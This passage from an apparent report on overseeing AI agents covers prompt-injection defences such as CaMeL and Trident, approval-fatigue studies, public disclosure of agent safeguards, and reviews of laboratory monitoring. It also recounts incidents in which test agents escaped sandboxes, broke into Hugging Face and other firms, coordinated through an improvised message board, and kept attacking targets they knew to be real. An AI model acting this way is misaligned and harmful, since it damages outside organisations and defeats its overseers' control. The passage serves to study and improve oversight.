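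Some tasks fail under CaMeL because the privileged model has to write its program without seeing the data the program will handle. An ordinary agent can read a search result and adapt, but CaMeL's privileged model must know in advance what form the result will take. Tasks that depend on what a message says are even harder. *Trident* includes a set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to outside content, such as paying a caterer's invoice and dealing with the other requests in the same email. CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, a policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. These tasks were designed to expose this weakness, so the result doesn't describe office work in general. *Trident* cites an earlier count, from the paper on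 the FIDES defence, in which only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on outside content in this way.

Better models may lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks that an agent divides among several others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures include the effect of fixing the plan in advance but not the effect of the label checks.

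### Successors to CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a group of agents can be insecure even if each agent uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The instruction did not change the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator passed it on with the summary in a message to a second agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the data to an outsider.

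Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps data labelled as it passes between agents. Across five models, injections succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and never with multi-CaMeL. It reduced the share of professional tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL examines one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "whoever opens an incident ticket must later close it or pass it on". Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a map of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner gets that path as feedback and tries again. In one experiment, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while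 a simplified CaMeL caught one. This was expected, since CaMeL cannot express most of the rules tested. CaMeL still handles checks that depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

*Trident* deals with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Its planner can revise the plan as it goes, but receives information about untrusted text only as answers to narrow questions. A second model reads the caterer's email and answers, for example, whether it contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. Longer values, such as the amount, stay hidden from the planner, which can still pass them to a tool. Before the email is read, a third model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, within limits set by an administrator.

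The system counts how much the planner learns, in bits. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit and a choice among three suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If the budget for answers is β bits and the budget for signals such as "this call failed" is σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

different courses of action, provided everything else stays the same. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't affect the agent's choice of steps. But the median run on the 45 tasks used at least 19 bits of answers and 5 of signals, which already allows more than 16 million courses of action. At that level, the bound is no great comfort. The budgets were too large to stop anything in the main tests, so the protection came from the sealed text, the rules and the user's approval.

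With GPT-4.1, *Trident* completed 54.2 per cent of these tasks under attack, compared with 9.8 per cent for CaMeL. No attack on *Trident* succeeded in these tasks if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, attacks succeeded up to 4.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model. *Trident* therefore recovers much of the usefulness that CaMeL loses, but part of its security again depends on users reading requests before approving them.

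### Do people read what they approve?

Approval fatigue occurs when people stop paying attention because they have approved so many harmless requests. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code on practice projects. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

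The testers knew that no real project was at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own monitor, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But other evidence suggests that people often approve without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants admitted to choosing "Always Allow" to make the requests go away, and only three said they read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions went ahead without a prompt, in some cases because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

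Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests, but this alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most commands are harmless. A better clue to fatigue is that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they are evidently willing to object when a request is rarer and easier to judge.

Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if the request hides what matters. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Choi and colleagues got three programming agents to merge malicious code by planting a fake tool result containing harmless code, which the agents reviewed instead of the real change. Each agent asked for approval before merging, but its explanation was based on the fake result and made the merge look safe.

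Human review also adds little to a good monitor. Anthropic's testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor missed, when at their overall rate they would have caught about 16. Combining their judgement with the monitor's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

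### Asking less often

Users could set general rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", to avoid repeated approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

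The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 per cent for approval of each action and 54 per cent for the model's review. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they often said yes when asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

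People who approved each action did far better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants had practised on examples and had only 18 requests to read, more than a third of which should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of harmless ones, which is closer to everyday use of an agent. The model's review did much worse in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, perhaps because an action that merely exceeds a request is harder to recognise than a plainly dangerous command.

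These results support asking for approval less often and making each request easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone and keeping stronger warnings for actions that can't. Maria's assistant could search her mailbox and the web without asking, then stop before sending anything to a new outside address and show her the address and the attachments. On its own set of tasks, *Trident* asked for approval about once per task under attack, and only 6 to 9 per cent of those requests showed the attacker's action.

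Firm limits can also reduce the damage from careless approvals. In *Trident*'s example, the administrator allows payments of at most $5,000, and only to three suppliers already on file. A hidden line in the caterer's email asks for payment to a different account. The system rejects that payment without consulting the user, so the user can't approve it by mistake.

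## How much oversight do deployed agents have?

A limit on an agent's payments protects a company only if the product offers one and an administrator has set it. It is hard to find out how often that happens because vendors choose what to publish about their products, and surveys rely on companies to describe their own practices. Only a few outside reviewers have looked at how AI laboratories monitor the agents they use internally.

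### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on products. It covers 30 products, selected from 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose among its tools, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely described tasks. It also had to be prominent, for example through heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The 30 products were 12 chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a web browser, and 13 enterprise platforms on which companies build agents for their own work.

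Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23 per cent responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The Index shows what vendors had made public by 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products' behavior, and a vendor may have good safeguards that it has never described. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something was absent.

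Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and together they have 240 entries. Of these, 135 (56 per cent) had no public information, compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries (about 8 per cent) in the other 37 fields, so the same vendors documented the rest of their products fairly well. The 56 per cent may overstate the problem somewhat, because one of the eight fields is for known incidents, and a blank there may only mean that no incidents were publicly known.

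Information was missing from 66 per cent of safety entries for enterprise platforms, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat applications. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

Of the 30 products, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. The researchers generally did not count a test of the underlying model as a test of the agent. Of the 13 products with the most autonomy, only four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

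### Records, approvals and stop controls

Several fields in the Index correspond to parts of structural oversight.

| Type of control | What the public information showed for the 30 products |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Documented for 9 |
| Approval before sensitive actions | 3 programming tools ask before editing files or running commands; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps, such as payments |
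| Live viewing of critical actions | Offered by 5 |
| Record of the agent's steps | Detailed for 10; a summary of the model's reasoning, without detailed tool calls, for another 6 |
| Usage monitoring | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit |
| Pause or stop | Documented for 20; not documented for 4 that run autonomously |

The Index's usage monitoring field covers activity statistics, while a separate field covers the record of what an agent did. Claude Code's entry under usage monitoring lists only that users can see how much context is used, meaning the amount of text the model is currently working with. A product among the 12 could therefore still keep a full execution trace, and one outside the 12 may offer little that would help someone investigate a leak. For many enterprise platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether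 customers can monitor individual runs.

The four autonomous products with no documented stop control were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. A company could presumably still stop one of these agents by cancelling its credentials or shutting down the workflow. But documentation matters more for a stop control than for most features, because the person who needs to stop the agent may be in a hurry and may not have set it up.

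A documented control may also stop more than necessary. Some enterprise platforms only let operators stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If a company's invoicing agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, the person on duty may have to halt customer support as well, and may hesitate for that reason. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, gave users no easy way to intervene after sending a request.

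### Supervised when built, unattended when running

Oversight is hardest to assess on enterprise platforms because it changes once the agent is deployed. An employee designs the agent, usually in a visual editor, by choosing its tools, its limits and the event that will start it. This stage is L1 or L2 on the autonomy scale, with a person directing or sharing the work. Once deployed, the agent often runs at L3 to L5. On six of the platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, an event such as a new email or a database change can start the agent, which then does the task without human involvement.

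Suppose Maria builds an agent that answers suppliers' emails. She tests it on a dozen old messages, corrects two of its replies and switches it on. From then on, anyone who knows the address can trigger the agent, even at three in the morning, and an attacker will write a message unlike the ones she tested.

In HubSpot Breeze, all of an agent's actions need approval by default, and the customer who creates the agent can change which ones do. But agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The damage they can do is somewhat limited because they mostly work with the company's own databases and tools. HubSpot had the security company PacketLabs try to break into the product but published neither the method nor the results, so customers cannot tell how much of the agent the test covered.

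The vendors of seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandbox or other containment. Two companies using the same platform can therefore have very different oversight, depending on their settings. The vendor's documentation doesn't show those settings, and the vendor may not see them either.

People outside the company have even less information. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six products present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from. A supplier who receives strange emails from Maria's agent, or a website owner who sees strange orders, may therefore not know that an agent is responsible or that they should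 alert someone.

### What changed during 2026

Some entries in the Index are already out of date. For example, it describes Claude Code as asking the user for permission before editing files or running commands. But since Anthropic made its monitoring model the default in August 2026, users no longer see most of these requests.

The largest developers, which already disclosed the most, have also published more about their agents since the Index closed, as Anthropic's 2026 system cards show. Their system cards contain little information about the enterprise platforms, where the gaps were largest, even when those platforms run on the same models. The Index's totals are best read as a starting point for comparison, and a buyer in December 2026 needs to check the product's current documentation.

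### Four in five AI tools?

The Index covers products, so it cannot show how many agents a typical company runs or whether its managers know about them. Most people turn to surveys for that. Reco, which sells AI security software, found in August 2026 that 80 per cent of AI tools operate with no oversight (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*).

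Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, reports that Reco used anonymised data its own platform had collected from 62 large enterprises in finance, healthcare, retail and consumer goods, and telecommunications. Reco counted a tool as overseen if the IT or security department had approved it. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, the tools included browser extensions and MCP servers.

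Reco benefits from a high number because it sells software to companies that worry about this problem, though the number may still be accurate. Unlike a questionnaire, data from a platform can include tools that managers have never heard of. But the 62 enterprises are not a random sample. They presumably use Reco's software, and they may have bought it because they had many unapproved tools or because they are more careful than other companies, so the number could be too high or too low for companies in general.

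The definition is a bigger difficulty, because many browser extensions are not agents and approval is only one part of oversight. An unapproved extension may only correct spelling, for example, and an IT department may approve an agent and then never look at its records.

Reco also counted tools, not how much people use them, so "80 per cent of tools" does not show how much of a company's AI work goes on unsupervised. Suppose a company has 100 AI tools. The IT department has approved 20 of them, which have 500 users each, and the other 80 have one user each. Then 80 per cent of the tools are unapproved, but they account for only 80 of 10,080 pairings of a user with a tool, or less than 1 per cent. The risk may still be large, because one of those 80 tools could be an agent with access to the payroll.

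A survey that measured the share of AI activity produced a much lower figure. Workplace Insight's *Uncontrolled use of AI in organisations linked to rising risk* (2026) describes a poll of 6,000 employees for Lenovo, which sells computers and AI services. The poll estimated that up to a third of AI activity was outside the IT department's formal oversight. The two results are compatible because a few approved assistants probably account for much of the activity. Lenovo's figure also has a weakness, because employees may not know what their IT department can see or may not want to admit to breaking its rules.

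In Reco's data, 79 per cent of third-party applications had approval, compared with 20 per cent of AI tools. This comparison received less attention but may be more useful. Reco's interest and its choice of companies could distort either figure, but they are less likely to explain such a wide gap. The companies had evidently not yet learned to control AI tools as well as they controlled ordinary software.

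Press reports can make such findings even less clear. Reco also examined 500 published MCP servers. Lagonsin reports that 62 per cent combined access to local files with outgoing network connections. Muncaster gives the same percentage for "agents" that could do both and also run commands. MCP servers are not themselves agents, so Lagonsin's description seems more accurate. In either case, the figure describes what published software could do and does not measure how many companies had installed it.

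### What counts as an incident?

Other surveys measure how many companies have had problems with agents. The analyst firm EMA found that 65 per cent of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). In another survey, more than half of British firms reported a rogue agent that affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). The second survey is linked to Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems.

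An agent goes beyond its scope whether it opens a folder it shouldn't or deletes a customer database, so a survey that puts both in the same category cannot show how serious the problem is. The word "rogue" is no clearer, because it suggests an agent that defies its owners, but a manager might use it for an agent that followed a badly written instruction.

It also matters that these surveys count firms, not agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its scope at some point in a year, independently of the others. A firm with 100 agents then has a chance of

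1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

of seeing it happen at least once. A result like EMA's is therefore compatible with agents that nearly always stay within their limits. It is also compatible with much worse behaviour that firms rarely notice, because a firm with no records will honestly answer that it has seen nothing. Better monitoring could make the reported number of incidents go up.

Survey questions about oversight can be just as vague. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Veeam, a company that sells data protection software, found that 70 per cent of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had automated AI workflows that touched sensitive data "without full oversight". A company that records every action but reviews only some of them might well say that its oversight is not full. In a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, described in *87%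 say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half said that their AI could act on its own. The 87 per cent in the title measures dissatisfaction, which even a manager with quite good controls could feel.

Independent surveys would be better evidence than vendors' reports. EMA's survey comes closest, assuming that no vendor paid for it, but its question was vague. A more informative survey would choose companies at random and ask how many agents each one runs, how many have a named owner and a readable record, and when somebody last tested the stop control. For now, the surveys support the claim that many companies know their control over AI tools is incomplete, but they are not good enough to estimate what percentage of companies do.

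### Outside reviews of the AI laboratories

The Index excludes agents that a company uses only internally, and Staufer and colleagues note that such agents at the leading AI companies are much harder to study. These companies have some of the most capable models, including unreleased ones, and use them on their own code and research. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

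The most relevant later review covers only Anthropic. In August 2026 the company argued in a long internal document that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection against its own agents. Asynchronous monitoring examines what an agent has already done, mostly with automated systems. Blocking measures, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of code changes, can stop an action before it takes effect. The difference matters most for irreversible harms such as a leaked file, which asynchronous monitoring can detect but not undo.

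In its report, Anthropic judged these protections "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so when a model's misalignment is unknown and affects its behaviour everywhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the models' limited capabilities are the main protection, the conclusion will need rechecking each time Anthropic builds a more capable model.

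The reviewers read the internal report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the published version. These examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would probably have been too reassured. Outsiders cannot check the reviewers' conclusion because the examples remain private.

The reviewers could not confirm how well the monitoring works. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's report. They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent, but independently estimating how many harmful actions the monitors miss would require testing the monitors or sampling the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes that did not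 alter the conclusions.

An earlier review followed a similar pattern. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed another part of an Anthropic risk report, on whether models could automate research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests, had persuaded it.

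Reviewers have since obtained more access, though this does not always help the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see much more, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it does not fill the gap on monitoring. But it shows that even if outsiders reviewed monitoring more closely, readers might have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

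Preparing for an outside review can expose what internal checks have missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the saved records of what the models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR's review. They included the record of a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

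Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is reassuring about unauthorised access over the internet, but it is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no such signs.

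## What happened when warnings about agents were missed?

Anthropic searched its transcripts in July 2026 because of a worse incident at OpenAI. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble as early as May and had investigated two alerts before the break-in. The company had the information it needed to act sooner, so the case shows where oversight can fail even when monitoring works.

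While taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, the agents went looking for the answers. They obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and code. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

### From the first sign to the public statement

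Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew, and what they understood | What happened to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of this, and saw an agent using an improvised message board to reach other agents | Training continued, and tests followed |
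| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and noticed the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage | Responders found that an internal software service was compromised; their leaders did not know about the message board | OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it |
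| 7 July | Testing resumed | The leaders knew about the compromise but not its wider significance | Cybersecurity tests restarted |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI had made the connection | Tests continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose | Tests continued |
| 19 July | A third alert reached OpenAI | Responders saw unexpected behaviour in a test, but no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
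| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both saw that they were probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its first statement | The public learned whose models were responsible | ExploitGym stayed blocked |

### Who could have stopped the tests?

The internal team had the earliest chance to raise the alarm, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain whether it could stop a run. Acting in May might also have changed the research model that later led the break-in, because OpenAI trained it while agents had this unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. Each week of delay may therefore have made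 the behaviour more likely.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that the employees saw no extra safeguards afterwards. It also includes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

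The emails identified a gap that OpenAI later acknowledged. The company had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but had not been running them on these tests. The emails were a general warning and did not predict this attack.

On 27 June, the responders knew that the suspicious activity was connected to a particular test and that agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI writes only that the on-call staff "advised" against the need for a stop, without saying why or who had the final decision. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert from one is easy to explain away. The activity did come from the test, but the agents were doing things that the test did not allow.

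The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July had the power to act. Their teams took the compromised service offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the known holes. They also reported a flaw to the software's maker. But they treated the problem as a break-in to one service and did not know about the message board. An internal team and the responders of 27 June had already seen the board, so the failure was in passing that information on.

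OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. The tests then restarted with the same models and the same tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents were on the internet again by just after midnight UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart. Repairing the service had not changed the agents' behaviour, and nobody was checking closely enough to notice a repeat.

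### The victim noticed first

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, so nobody there could decide how to respond. Hugging Face detected the attack and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI connected the attack to its models.

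OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research systems, and their activity there set off the alert of 19 July. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this alert either. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of one of OpenAI's servers, so they might have traced the attack to OpenAI.

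Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered the investigation of the agents, which had themselves run with reduced safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers.

OpenAI could pause a model when its staff recognised a problem. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* notes that on 20 July the company described pausing an unreleased model in a separate incident, after it had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Shutting down everything connected with the Hugging Face incident took longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, but it then found another version still in light use and shut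 it down on 29 July.

### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the safeguards that protect its commercial products. It normally instructs its models to stay within bounds, blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests and has a second model review risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI ran the second model on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In another experiment, adding the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

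This partly answers customers who want to know whether the product they use could do the same. Their risk is probably much lower, at least in OpenAI's own harness, although the evidence comes from the company's early experiments. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

The reply does not explain why staff left the tests running in June or restarted them in July. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but a flag helps only if somebody then stops the activity. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off anything that blocked the models, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. A monitor that only reads the records and alerts a person does not interfere with that measurement. Models with fewer internal restraints need more of this outside monitoring.

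OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been valuable, but a human team had seen unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. The estimate may also be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at recognising the same behaviour, and a different kind of incident would be a harder test.

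*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents. It objects to OpenAI describing such measures as "reducing misalignment", because catching a harmful action does not make the model less inclined to attempt it.

### A new rule for stopping

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. The most important remedy is that OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

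If both targets are met, a serious alert should lead to a pause within about an hour. That would have made a difference at Hugging Face, where the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one server to control across several groups of servers.

The rule's effect still depends on how the company rates each alert. Under the new rule, the responders on 27 June could not have called their alert false, because they had found agents misusing an internal service. They would have had to pause the run if the alert was rated among the most severe, but with a lower rating they might have made the same choice.

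OpenAI also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools that let responders halt every test of a given kind at once, and working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers a page. These plans suggest that in July it was unclear who had authority, and that the controls were slow. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also plans to reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task cannot be done.

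OpenAI paused some training while it made these changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on handling dangerous capabilities.

### How much of this can outsiders check?

The SANS Internet Storm Center warned in July that a statement such as OpenAI's can double as advertising because it shows off how capable the company's models are. That was a fair reason to be cautious about the claims of unprecedented skill, but it applies less to the missed alerts, because they embarrass OpenAI and it had little reason to invent them.

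METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's, but they investigated the models' behaviour rather than the decisions of OpenAI's staff. The public knows about those decisions mainly from OpenAI's own account and The New York Times' reporting. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, but in a shorter article published the same day, it writes that they "should" have. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its working practices affected the response.

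State authorities may uncover more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve its documents. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

The people best able to explain what happened may also be wary of speaking. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, and he says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

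OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, and it does not connect their dismissals with METR or the incident. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. In a joint letter, the three warn that dismissals like theirs discourage others from speaking up, and they urge OpenAI to keep its most advanced models open to close monitoring. This matters for the new rule on stopping because the rule relies on monitors that examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

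### Three months without an alert at Anthropic

People at OpenAI saw warnings and let the tests continue, while nobody at Anthropic noticed anything until the company reviewed its records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, as soon as it found signs of unexpected internet access. By the next day it had identified the three incidents that it disclosed later that month, the earliest of which dated from April.

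In the tests, the models tried to break into made-up companies. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The models reached real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

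Anthropic informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular, which ran the tests, and Anthropic had also missed it, although Anthropic had the transcripts all along. Transcripts can help a later investigation, but they cannot prompt anyone to stop a test unless someone reads them while it is running. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring, or a check of the internet connection before testing, could have revealed the problem sooner.

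It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information, but in all four runs that affected one of the organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, then convinced itself otherwise. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in. Better test environments would have prevented these incidents, but they would not have changed how Opus 4.7 behaves when it recognises that a target is real.

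### One contractor, several companies

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who said a mistake by Irregular had given a model internet access. The model, from Meta's Muse Spark family, then exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes this from the OpenAI incident, where an agent had to find its own way to get internet access.

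Meta did not name the affected company, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as very brief and vague. It gave readers little with which to judge Meta's oversight, while Anthropic's longer account gives them enough detail to ask why nobody noticed for three months.

Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during another test by Irregular (Willison, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four known Anthropic incidents, including the one Anthropic found in August, also happened in environments from a single partner. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular confirms that it unintentionally made internet access available and says it has fixed the problems.

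An outside company can give a developer an independent view of its models, but developers that rely on the same company can all inherit the same mistake. Anthropic, Meta and Google each needed someone to check Irregular's environments, and an outside test does not replace that check.

### What if the agent is allowed online?

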